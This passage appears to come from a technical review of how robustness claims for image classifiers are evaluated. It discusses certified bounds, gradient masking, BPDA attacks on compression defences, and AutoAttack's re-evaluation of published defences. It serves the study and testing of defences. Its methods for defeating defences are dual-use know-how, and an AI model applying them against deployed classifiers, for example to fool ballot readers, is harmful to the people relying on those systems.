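This guarantee is too small to explain the flat curves, although Qian and Wegman attribute them to it. The MNIST network's average gap is 2.8, which certifies a radius of about 1.4, while a certificate at radius 3 needs a gap of 6. On CIFAR-10 the average gap is 0.34, which certifies a radius of 0.17, about a ninth of the limit in the test.

Some images have gaps well above the average, so part of the plateau could still be certified. Qian and Wegman sorted the MNIST test images by gap and divided them into ten equal groups. Accuracy under attack was 95% in the group with the largest gaps and 67% in the next. An image that the attack fools within a distance of 3 cannot have a gap above 6. The second group must contain such images, because the network misclassifies too few clean images to account for the missing 33%. Since the groups are ordered by gap,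 none of the remaining 80% of images can have a gap above 6. The top two groups supply 16.2 of the 20.1 points, so at least 3.9 points cannot be certified. If the attack also fooled at least one image in the top group, as seems likely, at most the 9.5 points from that group can be certified.

The same figures suggest that the plateau may still be close to the true accuracy under attack. About four fifths of the surviving images come from the fifth with the largest gaps, as expected if they survive because their nearest adversarial examples are far away. Vanishing gradients are not an obvious problem either, since the norm of the matrix of logit gradients averaged 1.05 over the first 1,000 test images, though this was measured only on clean images and not along the path of an attack. On CIFAR-10, ten runs of 1,000 iterations gave the same accuracy as one run.

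However, Qian and Wegman used only one kind of attack at these limits, so their 20.1% accuracy and the adversarially trained network's 7.6% could both be too high. The ranking at a million iterations is more credible than the one at 1,000, but it is not proved.

In *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) measured the certified accuracy of Qian and Wegman's networks at smaller radii. On MNIST at a radius of 1.58, the nonexpansive network without adversarial training had a certified accuracy of 42.1%. Its accuracy was 86.9% under PGD and 85.8% under one-step FGSM, so its true robust accuracy lies between 42.1% and 85.8%. FGSM lowered accuracy more than PGD did, which suggests that the upper figure is too high. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, the corresponding network's true robust accuracy lies between 44.5% and 72.1%.

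Adversarial training raised the MNIST network's accuracy under the million-iteration attack from 20.1% to 24.4%, but lowered its certified accuracy at 1.58 to 27.6%. Qian and Wegman suggest that adversarial training makes the logits change more slowly near the training images. As evidence, they report that the average gradient norm fell from 1.05 to 0.83. The certificate does not reflect this slower change, because it assumes that the logits can change at the maximum rate everywhere.

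### Training against one norm, testing with another

Qian and Wegman write that adversarial training alone "provides little absolute defense" at the limits they tested. But the network they attacked had been trained on L∞ attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.3. That limit allows every L2 perturbation of norm up to 0.3, a tenth of the limit in the test, but excludes many larger ones. An L2 attacker with a limit of 3 can change a few pixels completely, which the training attacks never did.

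The ranking reverses when the attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.3. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts. Qian and Wegman's network kept 7.0% under 1,000 iterations of an L∞ attack, or 44.0% with adversarial training added.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained separate MNIST networks of the same architecture against each norm. They attacked 1,000 test images with an L2 limit of 2. The boundary attack in the table uses no gradients. It starts from an image the model misclassifies and moves it towards the clean one, checking only the predicted label. The last column counts an image as lost if any of the three attacks succeeded.

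| Training attack | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Boundary attack | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 78.1% | 78.4% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| L2 | 74.7% | 74.5% | 81.7% | 71.8% |

The L∞-trained network had many adversarial examples within the limit, and both gradient attacks missed most of them. This supports Qian and Wegman's interpretation for that kind of network. The L2-trained network kept 71.8% accuracy under all three attacks, so the weakness does not extend to adversarial training in general. But the test used a smaller limit than Qian and Wegman's and did not include a million-iteration attack.

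Tramèr and Boneh traced the failure of the gradient attacks to the network's first layer. Training against L∞ attacks had produced filters of the form ReLU(a · (pixel − 0.3)), which output zero until a pixel rises above 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, so an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 cannot push them over that threshold. An L2 attack can, but the filter's gradient is exactly zero until a pixel crosses the threshold, so it doesn't indicate which pixels are worth changing. Tramèr and Boneh also found such filters in one of Mądry and colleagues' own networks.

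Qian and Wegman acknowledge a similar problem in an appendix. They call the adversarially trained network's slow decline "an artifact of the attacker", caused by near-zero gradients, and expect that a better attack could reach 7.6% quickly. The boundary attack's result on a similar network supports this, since that attack by itself reduced accuracy to 14.0% at a smaller limit. The length of the decline therefore depends on how badly the Carlini-Wagner attack suits this network, and doesn't measure how much work every attacker would need.

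Weak gradients may also have influenced Qian and Wegman's choice of network. They used an L∞-trained network because other researchers had reported that L2 training gave less L2 robustness. Tramèr and Boneh's gradient attacks also put the L∞-trained network ahead, by three or four points, but all three of their attacks together put the L2-trained network ahead by 60. Weak gradients may also explain the L2 resistance that Mądry and colleagues reported for their MNIST network, since they measured it with PGD.

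Later results on CIFAR-10 also make adversarial training look better than Qian and Wegman's tables do. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) compared an adversarially trained network with Lipschitz-bounded networks under AutoAttack at an L2 limit of 0.5. The adversarially trained network kept 61.9% accuracy, and the best Lipschitz-bounded network kept 53.0%, but only the Lipschitz-bounded networks came with a certificate.

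### A lower and an upper bound for the same network

Chiron and colleagues state the relation between the three quantities:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The first inequality holds because the model is robust on every image counted as certified. The second is the upper bound given by an attack. All three figures must refer to the same norm and radius. A certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, so certified accuracy leaves out images that the model misclassifies before any attack.

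*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports both bounds for a network called BRONet-M. Its main layers are orthogonal, meaning they preserve the length of their input exactly. It correctly classifies 81.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The last column below is the difference between the two bounds.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Undecided |
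|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (0.14) | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 points |
| 72/255 (0.28) | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 points |
| 108/255 (0.42) | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 points |

At the smallest radius, the true robust accuracy is between 69.9% and 76.1%. No attack within that radius can take accuracy below 69.9%, however long it runs, so a curve that flattens at 76.1% is at most 6.2 points too high. At the largest radius, a curve that flattens at 62.6% could be as much as 22.2 points too high. The undecided images may have adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed, or they may be safe but have gaps too small for the certificate to cover.

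Accuracy under AutoAttack never fell below the certified figure, which Lai and colleagues take as a sign that their certificates are correct. This check is useful because a lower result would have exposed a mistake, but a faulty certificate could also pass it. They note that some earlier methods build their layers by approximation, so those layers may slightly exceed the Lipschitz constant that the certificate assumes.

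A low certified accuracy is weak evidence that a network is vulnerable. When Chiron and colleagues allowed a Lipschitz constant of 128, certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 fell to 0.8%. The same network kept 32.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at the larger radius of 0.5. Its true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between those figures, because the certificate has become too weak to narrow the range much.

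The lower bound from certification and the upper bound from attacks can also nearly meet. Lai and colleagues list published results for a CIFAR-10 network trained with interval bound propagation, which computes the range of values each layer can produce when every pixel may vary within its limits. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, its certified accuracy was 35.3% and its accuracy under attack was 35.4%, so a curve that flattens at 35.4% overstates the network's true robust accuracy by at most 0.1 points. The network classified only 48.9% of clean images correctly. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 44.5% accuracy at the same budget under the strongest attack that Qin and colleagues tried, but that figure has no useful lower bound.

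## Ballot readers and image compression: flat curves caused by unusable gradients

BIM uses only the gradient to choose the direction of each step. If the gradient is zero, the attack never changes the image. If the gradient is unrelated to the loss, the attack changes the image but does not make progress in increasing the loss. In both cases, accuracy stays flat from the first step, however long the attack runs. Two studies from 2025 contain examples, one of them in classifiers with no defence.

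### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

Gradient masking can arise by accident during training, as it did in the networks that Qin and colleagues trained with one or two attack steps, and in those whose loss surfaces the logit penalties had distorted. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They describe three kinds:

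- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence includes an operation with no useful derivative or because the arithmetic is unstable. One defence replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, which changes in jumps and so has a derivative of zero almost everywhere.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they classify an image. A gradient computed for one random choice may be wrong for the next.
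- Exploding or vanishing gradients come from very long computations, typically ones that feed the output of a network back in as input many times. The derivative of the whole is a product of many factors, which can become huge or tiny.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and found obfuscated gradients in seven. They broke six of these completely and one partly. One defence, which encoded pixels as ones and zeros, had kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' own iterated attack, but the team reduced this to zero. Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, which the team reduced to zero by averaging the gradient over many random choices.

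### A correct logit that leads by 200

Ordinary cross-entropy can also produce a gradient of exactly zero. If y is the correct class and p_j is the probability of class j, the gradient at the image is

∇J = Σ p_j (∇z_j − ∇z_y), summed over the wrong classes j

Suppose the correct logit is 200 higher than every other. Each wrong class then has a probability of about e^−200, or 1.4 × 10^−87. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10^−45, so the computer stores every p_j as zero. The whole sum is zero, and the sign of zero is zero. The BIM update becomes

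x₁ = Clip(x₀ + α · 0) = x₀

This is the shortest possible cycle, and it begins before the attack has tried a single perturbation.

Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, put the limit at a lead of about 103 in 32-bit arithmetic. It falls to about 88 in software that rounds the very smallest numbers to zero. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, show that a different problem starts at a lead of about 16.6. Above that, standard code rounds the correct class's probability to 1 and its share of the gradient to zero, while the wrong classes keep theirs. They study training, but an attacker's code does the same calculation. At leads between 16.6 and the limit, the attack would still push the wrong logits up but would have no information about how to push the correct one down.

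Some defended networks are far beyond either limit. Yu and Xu tested a CIFAR-10 defence called neural level sets, in which the top logit typically led the second by thousands. The network's accuracy was 81.3% on clean images and 79.1% after 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy. When the loss was instead the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, z_k − z_y, 100 steps reduced accuracy to 40.1%. The gradient of this loss, ∇z_k − ∇z_y, isn't multiplied by a probability, so it doesn't shrink as the lead grows.

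Dividing all the logits by a constant also works. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), the paper that introduced AutoAttack, did this to the same network. At the original scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective, but rescaling alone made the result much more accurate. Because rescaling changes no predictions, a developer could multiply the last layer of an undefended network by a large constant and make it falsely look robust to any attack that uses plain cross-entropy. *CE-based white-box adversarial attacks will not work using super-fitting* (2022) recommends something close to this. It trains a network until the cross-entropy gradient vanishes and presents the result as a defence against future attacks of that type, but an attacker can get around it just by choosing another loss.

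More precise arithmetic would not have fixed the attack on neural level sets, because even in 64-bit arithmetic the gradient rounds to zero once the lead exceeds about 744, and the leads in that network are well above that. Yu and Xu instead divide the logits by the current lead at every step, so that the lead is always 1. Their attack left the network with 40.06% accuracy.

They also attribute smaller gains, on networks whose leads are below 10, to reduced rounding error. On one of these networks, trained with TRADES, their loss lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 53.2%. That explanation is doubtful, because they found that ordinary PGD gave nearly the same accuracy in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding errors are about half a billion times smaller in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit, so the extra precision should have helped if rounding had been the obstacle. Rescaling the logits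 also changes how much weight each wrong class gets in the gradient, which may explain the gains instead. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep the rounding explanation and derive the scale from a worst-case error bound instead of setting it to 1.

### Ballot readers with no defence

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell blank bubbles on a paper ballot from filled ones. They assume the attacker is a printing firm that prints bubbles that look blank to voters but are read as votes by the counting machine. As far as they know, no real machine uses their models.

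The researchers trained several kinds of network on greyscale images of ballot bubbles, each 40 by 50 pixels. One training set had 42,679 clearly blank or filled bubbles. The other added 423,703 computer-generated marks close to the border between the two classes. ResNet-20, a small residual network, classified more than 99.9% of the clear bubbles correctly after training on either set.

They then attacked 1,000 clear bubbles, half blank and half filled, that the network had classified correctly. The last two columns of the table are for the network trained without the borderline marks.

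| Budget | PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logit gap | No borderline marks: either attack, cross-entropy | No borderline marks: Auto-PGD, logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.6% | 16.8% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 8/255 | 16.6% | 30.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 16/255 | 16.6% | 64.7% | 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 32/255 | 16.6% | 64.7% | 0% | 100% | 92.1% |
| 64/255 | 16.6% | 64.5% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
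| 255/255 | 16.6% | 64.4% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At a budget of 255/255, every pixel can take any value, so accuracy should be zero. PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 16.6% at that budget and at every smaller one. An iterated attack with momentum gave the same figures.

These results vary the budget and not the number of steps, but a separate test shows why more steps would not have helped. Mahmood and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD on 1,000 clear bubbles and checked the gradient at each step. On the network trained with borderline marks, the first gradient was exactly zero for 179 of them (17.9%). On the other network, it was zero for all 1,000. When the first gradient is zero, PGD leaves the image at its starting point, however large the budget or long the run. The shares of images with a zero first gradient are close to the accuracies of 16.6% and 100%, as one would expect if PGD fooled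 nearly every image it could move and never moved the rest.

Auto-PGD's results are stranger, because accuracy rose with the perturbation budget. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, since any perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 255/255. The 16.8% at the smallest budget is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy at every larger budget, which makes the 64.4% uninformative. A larger budget may have led to larger steps, which moved some images to points where the network was even more confident and the gradient vanished.

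Mahmood and colleagues trace the zero gradients to the last layer. They compare two borderline marks of the same class, only one of which gives a zero gradient. For that mark, the logits are 49.2 and −48.6, a lead of 97.8, and the wrong class has a probability of about 3 × 10^−43. For the other mark, the lead is 36.6 and the probability is about 10^−16, which is small but usable. Because 97.8 falls between the two limits of 88 and 103, the first probability becomes zero only if the software sets the smallest numbers to zero or a later multiplication reduces it further.

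They also suspect the shorter number format that graphics processors use for convolutions. It has fewer digits than ordinary 32-bit numbers, so it could alter the logits slightly. But because it covers the same range, it should not by itself turn a tiny number into zero.

These networks had no defence, and Mahmood and colleagues believe they are the first to report gradient masking in such classifiers. The easy task probably contributed. After a network classifies its training images correctly, cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the correct class's score moves further ahead of the others. Barron and colleagues found that in small networks, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, stops this lead from growing indefinitely. The ballot study trained ResNet-20 without weight decay.

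Replacing cross-entropy with the gap between the two logits, a simplified form of a loss that AutoAttack uses, fixed the problem. With this loss, the network trained with borderline marks misclassified all 1,000 images under Auto-PGD at the smallest budget. The other network was robust to small changes, at least against this attack, with 100% accuracy at 8/255 and 50% at 64/255. Its accuracy under the cross-entropy attack had been 100% at both budgets, which was plausible at 8/255 but badly wrong at 64/255, and an evaluator could not have seen that difference from the flat results alone.

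On two other models, a linear classifier and a vision transformer (CaiT), the two losses gave accuracies within 0.2 points of each other at every budget. The new loss made a large difference only where the cross-entropy gradient had failed.

The result for single-step FGSM doesn't fit this explanation. FGSM was also listed as using cross-entropy, yet it reduced the accuracy of the network trained without borderline marks to 50% at 64/255 and to zero at 255/255, almost exactly as the logit gap did. FGSM can't change an image whose gradient is zero, so that run must have computed the gradient differently. The failure may depend on details of the attack code as well as on the network.

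The attack was much weaker once the bubbles had been printed and scanned. After noise removal, the network trained with borderline marks still read 98.4% of the attacked blank bubbles correctly at a budget of 8/255.

### Repeated JPEG compression

The second study, *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), tested several versions of a deliberate defence on ImageNet. Lossy image compression discards fine detail, so some researchers have proposed compressing and decompressing every image before classifying it, in the hope of discarding the attacker's perturbation too. Räber, Aczel and colleagues had earlier reported that repeating the compression gave more protection.

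JPEG rounds many numbers, and rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so they used a smooth substitute for JPEG to compute gradients. They separately varied how many times the defence compressed the image and how many of those passes the attacker included when computing the gradient. They kept the number of PGD steps fixed throughout. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 8/255, with a dash for combinations they did not report.

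| Passes in the defence | Attack through 1 pass | 5 passes | 10 passes | 25 passes | 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 78.9% | – |
| 1 | 5.5% | – | – | 68.1% | – |
| 5 | – | – | – | 66.0% | – |
| 10 | 7.0% | 43.2% | 58.9% | 65.9% | – |
| 25 | – | – | – | 65.7% | – |
| 50 | 7.1% | 43.6% | 58.8% | 65.7% | 67.9% |

When the attack computes its gradient through a single pass, the defence has 5.5% accuracy with one pass and 7.1% with fifty, a gain of only 1.6 points. An evaluator who instead computed the gradient through every pass of the defence would see accuracy rise to 58.9% with ten passes and 67.9% with fifty. That is only two points below the accuracy on clean images, so the defence would look almost perfect.

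Accuracy depends almost entirely on the attacker's number of passes. The clearest evidence is in the top row, where the classifier has no defence. It gets 80.6% of clean images right, and an attack computed through 25 compressions that the classifier never applies lowers that only to 78.9%. Since these gradients barely reduce accuracy even without a defence, they can't be used to test whether a defence works.

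This resembles the third kind of obfuscated gradient, since each pass adds another factor to the derivative. A small gradient alone would not stop PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign, unless the values rounded to zero. More likely, the gradient no longer pointed in a useful direction, because the smooth approximation is slightly wrong at each pass and the errors build up.

The successful attack uses Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, a technique from Athalye and colleagues. The attacker runs the real defence to get the prediction, but computes the gradient as if a simpler, similar operation had replaced it. One compression is a good substitute for fifty because compressing an already compressed image changes it little. Accuracy on clean images was 71.5% after one pass and 69.9% after fifty. When a defence returns nearly the same image it received, the attacker can leave the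 defence out of the gradient altogether, as Athalye and colleagues did to get past JPEG in 2018.

### Learned compression

Räber and colleagues also tested neural networks trained to compress images. One of them, Hyperprior, is trained to keep the decompressed image as close as possible to the original, pixel by pixel. PGD with a budget of 8/255 barely lowered accuracy. After ten steps, it was 78.72%, compared with 78.73% on clean images. After 400 steps, on a sample of 5,000 images, it was 79.18%, compared with 79.20% on clean versions of the same images.

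They then replaced the gradient through Hyperprior with random numbers, and accuracy after 400 steps was 78.74%, so the real gradient was no more useful than noise. When they trained a second network to imitate Hyperprior and used its gradient instead, accuracy fell to 0.02%, which means the flat curve at 79% was almost 79 points too high. Even an attacker who did not know about the defence, and computed perturbations for the classifier alone, reduced accuracy to 27.2%.

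A third type of compression held up better. CRDR, another neural network, has a setting for realism. At a high setting, it fills in plausible texture, such as leaves on a tree, where compression has removed the original, so the result looks like a natural photograph. The table shows ImageNet accuracy under PGD with CRDR's own gradients. With no attack, accuracy was 46.1% at the low setting and 62.0% at the high one.

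| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 8.6% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| 200 | 7.7% | 19.9% | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

These gradients are clearly usable, because accuracy keeps falling as the attack continues. At 4/255, the realistic version kept 31% of its clean accuracy after 400 steps, compared with 17% for the other version, so its advantage doesn't come only from higher clean accuracy. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism itself makes the defence harder to attack, and that gradient masking does not explain the difference.

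The main comparisons, however, use ten steps for this attack, which makes the defence look much stronger than it is. At 8/255, the accuracy of the realistic version fell from 24.4% at 10 steps to 6.5% at 400, and it was still falling slowly. All attacks aimed directly at causing misclassification used cross-entropy, so a different loss might reduce accuracy further.

Some masking remains. Taking the gradient from a less realistic setting lowered ten-step accuracy at 8/255 from 23.9% to 21.2%. Repeating CRDR also helped modestly, and the best attack on the repeated version again used fewer passes than the defence did. Räber and colleagues' other evidence of masking is less convincing, because it compares a 100-step attack with a ten-step one. At 16/255, 100 steps with gradients from an imitating network left 8.0% accuracy, while ten steps with CRDR's own gradients left 13.9%. With 100 steps,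 CRDR's own gradients left 2.5%.

Realistic compression also did not improve the robustness of classifiers that were already robust. When Räber and colleagues placed CRDR in front of eleven leading ImageNet models from RobustBench, accuracy under PGD fell for every model at every budget.

Diffusion models, which clean an image by adding noise and then removing it, can produce even more realistic results, but their output varies randomly between runs. Räber and colleagues attacked one such defence on 64 images that it initially classified correctly, using gradients averaged over several random runs. From step 50 to step 100, accuracy fluctuated around 28.1%. Only nine images, or 14.1%, were classified correctly at every step. Best-so-far accuracy is harder to interpret here than for a deterministic model, because an image misclassified once may be classified correctly on the next run with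 the same perturbation.

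## AutoAttack's re-evaluation of more than fifty published defences

Researchers exposed most of the misleading curves described so far by tailoring an attack to each defence, changing the step size, loss or starting point until the attack worked. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein wanted a test that needs no tailoring. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), they combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack and ran it on more than fifty defended models. Accuracy was lower than the developers had claimed for 48 of the 49 deterministic models. The median drop, calculated from the paper's figures, was 3.9 points, and accuracy fell by more than ten points on thirteen models.

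### Plateaus at different step sizes

Croce and Hein object that ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout, behaves the same way whether it has 50 steps or 5,000, and does not adjust when progress stops. They found that the loss levels off after a few iterations except with extremely small step sizes, which do not give better results. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

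They tested four networks, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with Mądry and colleagues' method and with TRADES. On 1,000 test images per network, they ran PGD for 1,000 iterations at each of seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε, and plotted the best loss and accuracy reached so far. At every step size, PGD's loss tended to plateau below what their own attack, Auto-PGD, could reach. They ran Auto-PGD separately with budgets of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations. It reached a higher loss than PGD with momentum at every budget, and almost always a lower accuracy.

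A larger comparison shows how much the step size can matter. It used 100 iterations and five restarts on the full test set, with cross-entropy as the loss. Of the six CIFAR-10 networks in the table, the first three are adversarially trained and were discussed earlier. The fourth uses feature scattering, a variant of adversarial training, the fifth restricts the network's hidden features, and the sixth replaces the cross-entropy loss in training.

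| Defence | PGD, step ε/10 | PGD, step ε/4 | PGD, step 2ε | Auto-PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon2019 | 62.01% | 61.86% | 63.15% | 61.47% | 59.53% |
| Pre-training | 57.24% | 57.13% | 57.88% | 57.00% | 54.92% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% | 44.04% |
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% | 36.64% |
| Restricted hidden features | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% | 0.28% |
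| Replacement training loss | 85.72% | 85.73% | 85.67% | 85.58% | 0.00% |

On the first three networks, the choice of step size changes accuracy by less than two points, and ε/4 gives the lowest accuracy. On the next two, the largest step, 2ε, lowers accuracy far more than the others. A step of 2ε moves a pixel from anywhere in its permitted range to one end of that range, so the attack visits only corners of the box. Croce and Hein compare this to an informed random search and suspect that these defences have made the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient steps.

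Which defence looks better also depends on the step size. Feature scattering is almost ten points ahead of pre-training with steps of ε/4, but half a point behind with steps of 2ε. Under AutoAttack it is 18 points behind.

In the last row, the accuracies under all four gradient attacks agree to within 0.2 points, but all four are too high by more than 85 points. An evaluator who tried several step sizes and took the matching plateaus as confirmation would have been badly misled.

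### How Auto-PGD chooses its steps

Auto-PGD replaces the fixed step with a rule:

1. Start with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the box.
2. Take an ordinary PGD step from the current point to a trial point. Then move by three quarters of that step plus a quarter of the previous move, and clip the result to the box. The second part is the momentum.
3. Remember the point with the highest loss so far.
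4. At each checkpoint, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the previous checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since, which stops the attack from going round in a cycle.
5. After each halving, return to the best point and continue from there.

The checkpoints start far apart and get closer together. In a run of 100 steps they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack therefore explores the box with large steps first, and refines its best point later only if progress has slowed.

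In a run of 1,000 steps the first checkpoint comes at step 220, so from about step 22 onwards the attack differs from a 100-step run. Croce and Hein observed that with a larger budget the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. Stopping a 1,000-step run at step 100 would therefore understate what a 100-step run can do, and each point on a curve of accuracy against iterations needs its own Auto-PGD run. With separate runs, accuracy is not guaranteed to fall as the budget grows, as was also true of BIM with a step size of ε/T.

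### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The second change concerns the loss. Because scaling up the logits can make cross-entropy gradients vanish, Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − z_k) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, z_k is the largest wrong logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 leaves the loss unchanged because it scales the numerator and denominator equally. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the model classifies the input correctly, and is positive only when the model misclassifies it. The formula needs at least three classes, so it could not have been used unchanged on the two-class ballot readers.

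Cross-entropy has another weakness, which doesn't depend on scale. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare two altered versions of a CIFAR-sized image in a ten-class problem, attacked at ε = 8/255. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30.25% and the strongest wrong class 20.24%, so the attack has failed, with a cross-entropy of 1.196. In the second, the correct class has 34.74% and a wrong class 57.45%, so the attack has succeeded, but the cross-entropy is only 1.057. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore move away from the successful version.

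From the logits in that example, the DLR loss is about −0.36 for the failed attack and 0.13 for the successful one, so the successful attack scores higher, as it should. Liu and colleagues instead use an attack that first lowers the probability of the correct class and then, in later stages, raises the strongest wrong class by pushing down competing classes. They report that it outperforms earlier attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also attributes overestimates of robustness to the mismatch between the usual losses and actual errors. It reports that a standard optimiser with a better objective matches AutoAttack without needing restarts.

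Across the 43 models trained against L∞ attacks, changing the loss lowered average accuracy more than changing the step rule did. With cross-entropy, the best fixed-step version of PGD left 54.84% accuracy and Auto-PGD left 54.00%. With the DLR loss, they left 50.47% and 48.53%. Switching to Auto-PGD therefore lowered accuracy by 0.8 points with cross-entropy and 1.9 with DLR, while switching to DLR lowered it by 4.4 points with fixed-step PGD and 5.5 with Auto-PGD. Using the simpler gap between the logits as the loss worked about as well as DLR on average, but on individual models it left accuracy up to 21 points higher.

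### The four attacks in the ensemble

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as lost if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps from one starting point.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image.
- FAB, also for 100 steps towards each of those nine classes. It looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
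- Square Attack, the random search over square patches, with 5,000 queries.

The last two attacks, FAB and Square Attack, are included for defences on which PGD fails. Croce and Hein measured each attack's largest gap to the best of the four on the same model. The gap was 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but less than 12 for the targeted version of Auto-PGD. Targeted Auto-PGD had its largest gap on k-winners-take-all, a defence that makes the classifier's output jump as the image changes. FAB did not lower accuracy at all on that defence, while Square Attack lowered it from 79.3% to 20.4%.

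Targeting each class in turn lowered accuracy further than untargeted attacks did, even on well-behaved networks. On Carmon2019, five untargeted restarts with the DLR loss left 60.64% accuracy, and nine targeted runs left 59.54%. On feature scattering, the same attacks left 48.96% and 37.29%. The targeted attack took 900 steps and the untargeted one 500, but the earlier comparison of 100-step runs gives little reason to think that 400 more untargeted steps would have closed the gap.

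### Claimed accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack

The four CIFAR-10 defences below cover the range of original attacks, from ten steps to tens of thousands. The perturbation budget was 0.02 for the ensemble and 8/255 for the others.

| Defence | Original attack | Claimed accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse ensemble, no adversarial training | 10 steps | 30.4% | 0.00% |
| Pre-training | 20 steps | 57.4% | 54.92% |
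| Mądry and colleagues | 20 steps | 45.8% | 44.04% |
| Local linearity (Qin and colleagues) | 200 steps, 180 restarts | 52.81% | 52.84% |

Croce and Hein list the claim for the third network as 47.04%, while Mądry and colleagues' own paper gives 45.8%. AutoAttack is below both.

The last row is the only case where AutoAttack did not lower the claimed accuracy. Its figure was 0.03 points higher, or three images in 10,000. The original attack used 36,000 steps on each surviving image, whereas AutoAttack takes at most 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries. AutoAttack's results also agree with those of earlier hand-made attacks on the other adversarially trained networks. Qin and colleagues reduced the third network's accuracy to 44.5%, and Marius Mosbach reduced the pre-trained network's to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images, which is within sampling error of AutoAttack's 54.92%.

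How far accuracy fell under AutoAttack depended at least as much on the defence as on the length of the original test. Feature scattering, for example, still had 66.8% accuracy after 100 steps with five restarts at the usual step size, but AutoAttack reduced it by another 30 points.

The re-evaluation changed the ranking of the defences. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the five with the highest reported robust accuracy had claimed between 58.6% and 68.7%. Under AutoAttack, four of these fell to between 26.9% and 36.6%, below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' older network. The fifth, Carmon2019, dropped only three percentage points and ranked first.

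Rankings can also change with the length of the attack alone, as in Qian and Wegman's million-iteration test. Dong, Fu and colleagues therefore plotted full accuracy curves for many defences in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020). They found that two models can swap ranks under the same attack when the perturbation budget or the number of iterations changes, so a comparison at one setting may not hold at another.

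The re-evaluation also covered randomised defences, for which Croce and Hein averaged each gradient over 20 runs of the model, left out FAB and repeated the final measurement five times. All nine measured accuracies were below the claimed ones, seven of them by more than ten percentage points. One model had a claimed accuracy of 47.6% at a budget of 8/255, but the re-evaluation measured 9.9%.

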